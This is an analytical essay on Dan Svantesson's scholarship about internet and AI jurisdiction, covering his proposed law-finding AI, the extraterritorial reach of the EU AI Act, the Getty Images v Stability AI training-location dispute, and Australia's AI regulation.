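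He also found the threshold unclear. As an example of a business that should comply, European regulators had described a Japanese web shop that has a site in English, lists prices in euros and ships several orders a day to the EU. Svantesson asked what would happen if the shop stopped taking euros, or received only one European order a day.

The e-evidence proposals required a "substantial connection" between the service provider and the EU. Svantesson was pleased to see his own phrase until he read the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), under which targeting a member state was enough to establish such a connection. He preferred the procedure for conflicts with foreign law, in which a court would weigh each country's connection and interests and the consequences for the provider. He had wanted a similar assessment for Microsoft's emails in Dublin.

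*Bolagsupplysningen* concerned a company that wanted a website to correct information about it and delete readers' comments. The Court of Justice held that the company could sue for this, and for compensation for all its damage, in the country where it had its centre of interests. It reasoned that online content is in principle available everywhere, so a request to correct or remove it is "single and indivisible". Svantesson could not tell whether the judges meant worldwide removal. If they meant removal only within the EU, their reasoning made the order impossible to obey, because an indivisible removal cannot be limited to one region. He also thought the premise was wrong, since websites already varied their content by location. The judges had taken their view of the technology from a case decided in 2011.

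The exercise partly answers Muir Watt's objection that the principles are too vague to apply, because they helped Svantesson identify particular defects and suggest repairs. But he acknowledged that his analysis was subjective. Someone who thinks that selling to EU residents is itself a substantial connection would judge Article 3 acceptable on that point, and the principles do not settle the disagreement.

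Svantesson also admitted that his use of the principles was "somewhat schizophrenic", because he treated them both as a description of what underlies jurisdiction and as a test that some claims fail. He answered that a system can rest on principles that individual claims depart from. He cited states' resistance to one another's claims, such as the American injunction against the Canadian order in Equustek, as evidence that states still accept the limits. Such resistance shows that states object when others reach too far, but not that they restrain themselves.

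He suggested that courts could read the principles into the EU's founding treaties. He reasoned that the treaties commit the EU to observe international law and that the principles express international law on jurisdiction, so courts should interpret EU legislation to stay within those principles. The second premise is doubtful because, as Ryngaert had pointed out three years earlier, states treat reasonableness as optional.

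In a prediction that mattered for his later work on AI, Svantesson expected the EU to keep relying on representative localisation, which requires a foreign business to appoint a representative inside the market it serves. A business may accept this requirement for the EU, because one representative covers every member state. He doubted that it would appoint separate representatives for Afghanistan, Argentina and Australia.

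### An offence of algorithmic manipulation

In 2017 Svantesson and William van Caenegem, a colleague at Bond, proposed a criminal law against secretly manipulating search results and social media feeds for political purposes. They argued that Australian law already dealt with misleading commercial messages of this kind, but not political ones.

Svantesson and van Caenegem suggested punishing anyone who "does anything with the intention of dishonestly obtaining a political gain" from algorithmic manipulation. Political gain would include favouring or undermining a political view, organisation or individual. They contrasted this with Canada's criminal code offence of knowingly publishing false news, which they thought governments could abuse. Their proposed offence would depend on the method, not on whether the message was true or acceptable.

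Because the proposal focuses on method, a judge would not have to decide what is politically true. But it depends heavily on the definition of "algorithmic manipulation", which it leaves for later. Political campaigns routinely try to raise their pages in search results, and under the draft wording, the word "dishonestly" would have to distinguish this from using a hidden network of fake accounts.

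The authors acknowledged that if the manipulation came from abroad, Australia might need help enforcing the law from the government that had ordered it. They still thought the offence worth having, because making something an offence also shows people what society will not accept. In the Lawyers Weekly article *Academics call for laws to defuel fake news*, Svantesson said that acting early would put Australia "a little bit ahead of the game".

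### A machine to find the law

In 2019 Svantesson saw AI as a possible remedy for hyper-regulation. *A Vision for the Future of Private International Law and the Internet*, his post for the *Harvard International Law Journal*'s website, began with a person in Canada who emails somebody in China about somebody in Romania. The laws of three countries are mainly relevant. If she instead posts on an American social media site where she has friends in 100 countries, she is exposed to the laws of a vast number of states. To know her legal position, she would need to examine the laws of every state in the world, including their rules of private international law. Svantesson thought this was perhaps impossible for a human but "just the sort of task at which AI thrives".

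He wanted a system that could do two things:

1. identify the norms that make up the contextual legal system for a given activity; and
2. reconcile those norms, or at least balance them, where they clash.

To build it, developers would need a model of the law. Svantesson borrowed a method called modular argumentation from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung and the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor. Each module holds a legal system or part of one, and the program calls on a module to answer a specific question. Earlier models had mostly dealt with whether a given country could hear a case or apply its law. His would start from the activity and collect every norm that applied to it.

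The model would also have to treat each area of a country's law separately. Suppose a company in state A sells something to a consumer in state B. State B has a strong connection to the sale and a good reason to apply its consumer law. It has a weaker case for applying its corporate governance rules to the company, and none for applying its marriage law to the company's employees. The three core principles would guide decisions about which laws a state could apply.

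The system would also need the text of the laws. Many states already put theirs online, and Svantesson argued that the rest should do so if they wanted to credibly bind foreigners. He expected differences in language and legal concepts to be difficult to handle, but thought AI could soon overcome the language barrier. A system could be useful even if it started with only defamation or consumer contracts, only certain countries, or only the laws that matter most to news publishers. He wanted work on these smaller versions to begin immediately.

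He saw several uses for the finished system. It could help individuals and companies predict their legal risks. Lawyers could use it to find clashes between the laws that bind their clients, and law schools could use it for teaching. Reformers could use it to spot hyper-regulation and draft rules that conflict less. At the extreme, courts could use it for information or even to decide cases, though he thought transparency, explainability and fairness would then be paramount.

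### "Very far away from succeeding"

Svantesson wrote in 2019 that "the required technology already exists", because none of these tasks needed an AI that could think across every field. He said "all that remains" was to model the law, obtain the data and feed both into a suitable system. Five years later, in *AI and Private International Law*, he repeated the proposal but said that it strayed into hype and that "we are very far away from succeeding with anything like that". He did not explain the change. The two statements are compatible if the modelling and the data were always the hard part, but the 2019 wording understated how hard they were.

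He reported no prototype or test to support the statement in either work. The 2024 remark is also a poor guide to what AI can do now, because language models have improved a lot since then. They can translate and summarise a foreign statute in seconds. A fair test of his first task would be harder. A system would have to list every law that applies to a set of real posts in, say, twenty countries, and lawyers from those countries would check what it missed.

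Even a system that passed would face obstacles that better AI cannot remove. It cannot read a law that a state has not published, or a judgment it has no permission to open. It cannot determine at the time of posting where a reader will be next week, though it could estimate the risk. Some laws also give no definite answer, so for the Japanese web shop with one European order a day, the system could only predict what a court would decide.

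Reconciling the laws is a different problem. Svantesson wrote that an advanced system could rank clashing norms by "agreed criteria", and suggested borrowing from *forum non conveniens*, competition law and recent work on whether laws share the same values. But the countries concerned may not agree on any criteria. In his 2020 post he imagined a Dutch citizen writing something on an American platform that is legal in both countries but offends the Chinese Communist Party. A machine could report the clash accurately, but before it could determine which law should prevail, someone would have to decide how much free speech counts against a state's control over what people read within its borders. His third core principle calls for weighing such interests but does not specify how much each should count.

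Only some of the four uses depend on a ranking. Someone who wants to know her legal risk mainly needs to know which laws apply and how likely each state is to enforce them, and reformers can count clashes between laws without resolving them. Even without a ranking, a user who sees the laws of 100 countries side by side may obey the strictest, which would give the most censorious governments more influence over what she writes. A court, however, needs the ranking. If Dutch and Chinese judges used the same system with different criteria, they would get different answers, much as they do now.

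## The cross-border reach of AI laws, 2021–2026

Since 2021 Svantesson has written less about AI as a tool for finding the law and more about how far the laws on AI should reach. He is still at Bond, where he co-directs the Centre for Space, Cyberspace and Data Law. He is also a visiting professor at Lund University in Sweden and an affiliated researcher at the Norwegian Nobel Institute, and he keeps his ties to Stockholm and to Masaryk University, which gave him its medal in 2025. In the interview on Lund University's *Dan Svantesson*, he said that a personal reason for choosing Lund was that he grew up in the region, Skåne. At Lund, he plans to work out how his alternative to territoriality would apply online within private international law.

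Bond University lists him as a partner investigator on the project "Responsible AI, Privacy and Emerging Technology Governance", which began in 2023, but AI is a fairly small part of his recent work. The 2025 and 2026 publications and talks on his Bond research page are mostly about jurisdiction, data protection in the metaverse, cyber defence and peace. They include a May 2026 chapter proposing a reform agenda for private international law and a talk on "the dangers of perfect jurisdiction" at a Nobel symposium. His views on AI laws appear mainly in a short 2021 article and a 2024 paper.

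### The draft AI Act and Australia

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. Svantesson's article *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* appeared online in the *Alternative Law Journal* that December and in print in March 2022, about two years before the EU adopted the law. He told Australian readers that the Act would affect their country and that they should take note early. Most of the six-page article examines the rules that determine when the Act applies to Australians.

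Those rules are in Article 2. The draft distinguished between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and users, who use one in their work. It covered providers on the EU market, such as an Australian company selling recruitment software to a Danish employer. It also covered users located in the EU, such as an Australian firm using that software in its Berlin office. The third group was providers and users outside the EU whose systems produced results used there. This would include a contractor in Sydney that ran job applications through its own system for a client in France, even if it never sold the system, because the client would use the results in France.

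| Group | Draft of April 2021 | Final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based | Covered | Covered; the Act also names general-purpose AI models |
| Professional users in the EU | Covered | Covered, under the name "deployers" |
| Providers and users outside the EU, if someone uses the system's output in the EU | Covered | Covered |
| Importers, distributors, some product manufacturers and authorised representatives | Not listed in Article 2 | Covered |

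All three original grounds remained after three years of negotiation. The main addition for foreign developers was general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which the Commission had not mentioned in 2021. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, Clark and Rowe (2024) gave Australian businesses much the same warning in *Europe’s AI Act takes effect* that Svantesson had given them before the text was final.

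### Six old problems

In *AI and Private International Law*, Svantesson complained that lawmakers and scholars were concentrating on what AI laws should require and neglecting which country's law would apply. They had done the same with data privacy, he wrote, and had noticed the cross-border questions only when enforcement abroad disappointed them. He listed six problems that the internet had already raised:

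1. Lawyers have not agreed on which connections justify a country in hearing a case or applying its law.
2. Claims of jurisdiction spill over, affecting countries that the court or legislature had no right to regulate.
3. Several countries claim the same conduct, which can lead to hyper-regulation.
4. Some conduct falls into a gap where no country's law applies.
5. States make broad claims of their own but are reluctant to enforce one another's judgments.
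6. Nobody has settled what intermediaries, such as platforms and search engines, should have to do.

He thought all six applied equally to AI, and that AI added little to them. AI can make it harder to work out whom to sue, particularly if a product is complex or the operator is a "decentralised autonomous organisation", which runs on software and may have no conventional management. Courts will also have to decide whether an AI system that deals with a foreign consumer has "targeted" the consumer's country. But they already face versions of both questions. He suggested that AI would raise fewer new issues as it improved, because its output would look more like a person's.

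Svantesson anticipated the objection that if the issues are not new, they are not urgent. He answered that AI regulators will have to deal with them anyway and can learn from mistakes in other fields. This is persuasive, because it is easier to set a sensible limit on a law's reach while drafting it than after thousands of foreign companies have started to rely on the law or ignore it. His list is less useful for deciding what that limit should be, since by his own account skilled scholars had made "remarkably little progress" on the first problem over several years.

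### Where does training happen?

Copyright has had the most attention of any cross-border issue in AI law. Developers train models on text and images copied from the internet, often without permission. A national copyright law normally covers only copying within that country, so whether it applies may depend on where the training took place.

Svantesson imagined an Italian company developing an AI tool with staff in India and Nigeria, and with the model and its training data on cloud servers in the United States and Singapore. He thought only a lawyer could believe that this training had one location. A court might look for the operation's centre of gravity, or might equally well find that the training happened in all these countries at once. It would also have to decide whether small facts matter, such as an employee working for a couple of hours during a stopover in Singapore. He saw the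 location of training as the same kind of legal fiction as the "place" of an online defamation, and did not expect countries to agree on it any more than they had on defamation.

His real example was the photo agency Getty Images' English case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. He mistakenly described the key question as whether Stability AI, an English company, was located in the United Kingdom. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that when a judge refused to throw out the claim before trial in December 2023, the core issue was where Stable Diffusion had been trained.

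The facts that emerged were close to Svantesson's hypothetical. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the first version of Stable Diffusion grew out of research at two German universities. Stability gave two of the researchers online access to computing resources it rented from Amazon. Shortly before closing submissions in the twelve-day trial in June 2025, Getty abandoned its claim over training because it had no evidence that any of the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

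So the court never had to decide where the copying was centred. A copyright owner suing under English law needs to show only that some relevant copying happened in the country, even if more of it happened elsewhere. This makes Svantesson's puzzle a little less troubling than he suggested. Proving where the copying happened is difficult in practice, because the developer usually knows where its machines were and the copyright owner does not.

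Getty still had an argument that did not depend on where the model was trained. English law also forbids a business to import an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, and Getty said the trained model was such an article. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, such as a file stored in the cloud, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. She contrasted the model with a memory chip in an earlier case, which had briefly held a copyright work. Training on Getty's pictures had altered the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), but the weights had never stored the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over watermarks that appeared on some images from early versions of the model.

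Getty's argument, if it succeeds on appeal, would have much the same effect as market-based jurisdiction. A developer could train a model anywhere, but could not bring it into the British market if training it in Britain would have been illegal. Getty's counsel warned that people could copy works abroad and import what they made from them. The judge thought Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that was not itself a copy, though she suggested that Getty might have a case in the country where the training took place.

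In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a December ruling on the consequences of the judgment, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the point before. She also insisted that the order record that Getty had abandoned the training claim, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. A week after the English judgment, a Munich court took a different view of what a model contains, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Svantesson's prediction that developers and copyright owners would have to live with conflicting laws therefore looks sound.

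### A candle in a glass

Svantesson suspected that the solution lay in copyright law. He argued that Australia already has plenty of jurisdiction. Its Federal Court rules, for instance, allow claims against foreign defendants when a wrongful act happens partly in Australia or causes damage there. In his view, the country has to decide whether to make this kind of training a breach of copyright.

For companies that do not want to wait, he suggested a different route, based on *Sapphire Group v Luxotico*, a 2021 case in New South Wales. Sapphire owned an Australian trademark for candles in a glass. A former employee, Mr Staples, started his own company and registered the same mark in China. Sapphire said he did this to keep it out of the Chinese market, which he denied. While related cases went on in China and Hong Kong, Sapphire sued in Sydney for intentionally causing economic harm by unlawful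 means. It asked the court to order the defendants to stop using the Chinese trademarks and either cancel them or hand them over. The court accepted jurisdiction, reasoning that an Australian company suffers its financial losses in Australia.

Svantesson thought an Australian company could perhaps sue at home if an American developer copied its data from servers in several countries and trained a model on it in the United States, even if all of this was lawful under American law. He called such a suit an option for "creative litigants" and did not predict that the company would win.

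The claim looks weak. The company would have to prove that the developer intended to harm it, but developers generally collect data because they want it. The company would also need to identify an unlawful act, which is difficult when the example assumes the conduct was legal where it happened. Australian courts apply the law of the place of the wrong to torts committed abroad, so the parties would soon be arguing about location again. If the company won, it would probably need an American court to enforce the judgment.

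The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with Svantesson's other work. A rule that treats every Australian company's losses as suffered in Australia lets those companies sue there over conduct anywhere in the world. He had criticised effect-focused rules like this since 2006.

### When someone in Europe uses the output

Svantesson's main objection to the final AI Act concerns the third ground in Article 2, which covers foreign providers and deployers when the system's output "is used in the Union", though he thought the reason for it "clear and fair enough". Without this ground, a French company could avoid the Act by sending job applications to a contractor in Sydney and using only the resulting scores.

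But the wording of the EU's AI Act reaches much further. Svantesson gave the example of an AI system outside Europe that generates new sounds for music software. If a musician in Europe uses one of the sounds, the Act appears to apply to the system's provider. He thought this was harmless in practice, because the system is not high-risk, but hard to justify in principle.

A literal reading may not be quite harmless, because the Act also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The maker of the sounds could have to comply because of one customer's customer in Europe. However, Recital 22 of the final Act, which explains the output ground, refers to output that the foreign company *intended* for use in the EU. If courts read Article 2 in that light, the Sydney contractor would still be covered, but the maker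 of the sounds probably would not. That would be close to the rule Svantesson proposed for defamation in 2005, which depended partly on where the publisher meant to publish. But a recital cannot override the article it explains, and the drafters left room for doubt by not including the word "intended" in Article 2.

### A representative in every market

Article 22 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before selling a high-risk system there. Svantesson approved of limiting the rule to high-risk systems, but objected that if every country did the same, a small online business would need a representative in each of its markets, which would threaten e-commerce as we know it. The Act's requirement is slightly wider than he indicated, because Article 54 imposes a similar duty on foreign providers of general-purpose models, with an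 exception for some open-source ones.

The EU justifies its treatment of foreign providers as necessary for a "level playing field". Svantesson replied that an Australian company has to pay for a representative in the EU, while a Swedish one does not. He added that the argument would be even less appealing if other countries made European companies appoint representatives too.

He was right about the cost, but the EU has the stronger argument here. European regulators can already send a Swedish provider questions, inspect its documents and fine it. An Australian provider with no office in Europe might be able to ignore them. If the EU could enforce the same safety rules only against its own companies, those companies would be at a disadvantage. Requiring a representative reduces the difference at some expense to the foreign company. For a high-risk system, that expense is likely to be small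 compared with the cost of the testing and documentation that the Act requires anyway.

The objection about scale is stronger because it applies whether or not the EU's own rule is fair. If small countries copied Article 22, foreign companies might stop selling to them rather than pay for another representative.

Svantesson also thought Europe was suffering from "lawbesity". To work out its duties for an AI system, a company has to read the AI Act together with the GDPR, the E-Commerce Directive, the Digital Services Act, national laws and treaties. He noted that rules such as Article 2 of the AI Act function as private international law without being labelled as such, which makes the traditional rules somewhat less important. Because AI laws concern how a society wants to operate, he expected courts to refuse more often to apply foreign law that offends their own country's public policy.

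Svantesson expected an EU law on AI liability "soon", but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In November 2025 it also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI in products such as machinery. The delay would cover Article 22, so European regulators have had little chance to show whether representatives make enforcement easier.

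Their experience with privacy law suggests why they want them. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR. The American company had collected photographs of people's faces from the internet for a facial-recognition database. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the decision unenforceable.

### Are countries converging on the market?

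Svantesson saw signs that countries might be moving towards his idea of market sovereignty. He pointed to Article 2 of the AI Act, to Australian laws that apply to foreign companies carrying on business in the country, and to the American "minimum contacts" test, which dates from 1945. He thought each depended roughly on whether the company was present on the market.

The evidence of agreement on how far AI rules should reach is mixed. The first ground in Article 2 depends on selling in the EU, but the output ground, which Svantesson disliked, can apply to a company that has never offered anything there. The American test is weak evidence of agreement because it determines whether a court may hear a case against an outsider, not whose AI rules the outsider must follow.

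Wang (2024), in *Do not go gentle into that good night*, found that the EU openly extends its AI rules abroad on several grounds, while China regulates particular uses of AI and claims a narrower territorial reach. However, China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the authorities can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. This closely resembles what Svantesson described in 2014, including the "market destroying measures", so China may fit his theory better than the EU does.

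Wang also concluded that the real reach of an AI law depends on the size and attractiveness of the market behind it, and advised other countries to consider their soft power before claiming to regulate abroad. This supports Svantesson's theory as a description of power. But Wang also warned that extraterritorial AI laws sometimes work as "legal imperialism" and widen the gap between strong and weak countries, which strengthens the objection that the theory favours large markets. As a remedy, Wang proposed limiting what the theory would permit by using another of Svantesson's ideas, the "inner morality of extraterritoriality", a framework for judging whether such a law is legitimate.

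Even if countries agreed on when they may regulate, they might not agree on what to require. Supporters of the AI Act hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU standards worldwide because the EU market is too large to leave and separate versions are too expensive. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thought this unlikely for AI because the risks are too uncertain, the market may be less concentrated than that for internet platforms, and much of the Act consists of procedures whose content regulators have yet to fill in. Crum expected governments to try different approaches and copy what works, which might or might not lead to common rules. Early signs also made a Brussels effect look unlikely. The United States and Britain declined to sign a joint statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the American government was pushing back against EU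 digital rules. Crum made this forecast soon after the Act took effect and acknowledged that it was too early to measure the Act's influence.

If Crum is right, convergence on market-based jurisdiction could make hyper-regulation worse. A developer selling in thirty countries would be subject to thirty AI laws, each with a good claim to apply but different requirements. Svantesson knew that the market test needed limits. He wanted something like *forum non conveniens* to balance the interests involved, as his core principles require, but wrote, "I do not think that we have that yet".

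The market test can also be too narrow. Clearview had collected Europeans' photographs but said it had no European customers, so there was no EU market to exclude it from. Australia would have the same problem with a developer that trained a model on Australian data but sold it only in the United States.

The legal guide Legal 500 reported in 2026 that Australia still had no general AI law and relied mainly on existing laws, with some targeted changes. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs and personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people. The Act also covers foreign companies that carry on business in Australia, so they will have to make these disclosures too.

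In July 2026 the government also announced an Office of AI to oversee mandatory standards, and repeated that companies should not train models on Australian content without the artist's consent. A ban on training within Australia would not affect a developer whose servers are in Texas. The EU has tried to address this problem by requiring anyone who puts a general-purpose model on its market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Australia could copy that rule, but its success would depend on developers valuing a market of about 28 million people enough to change how they train.
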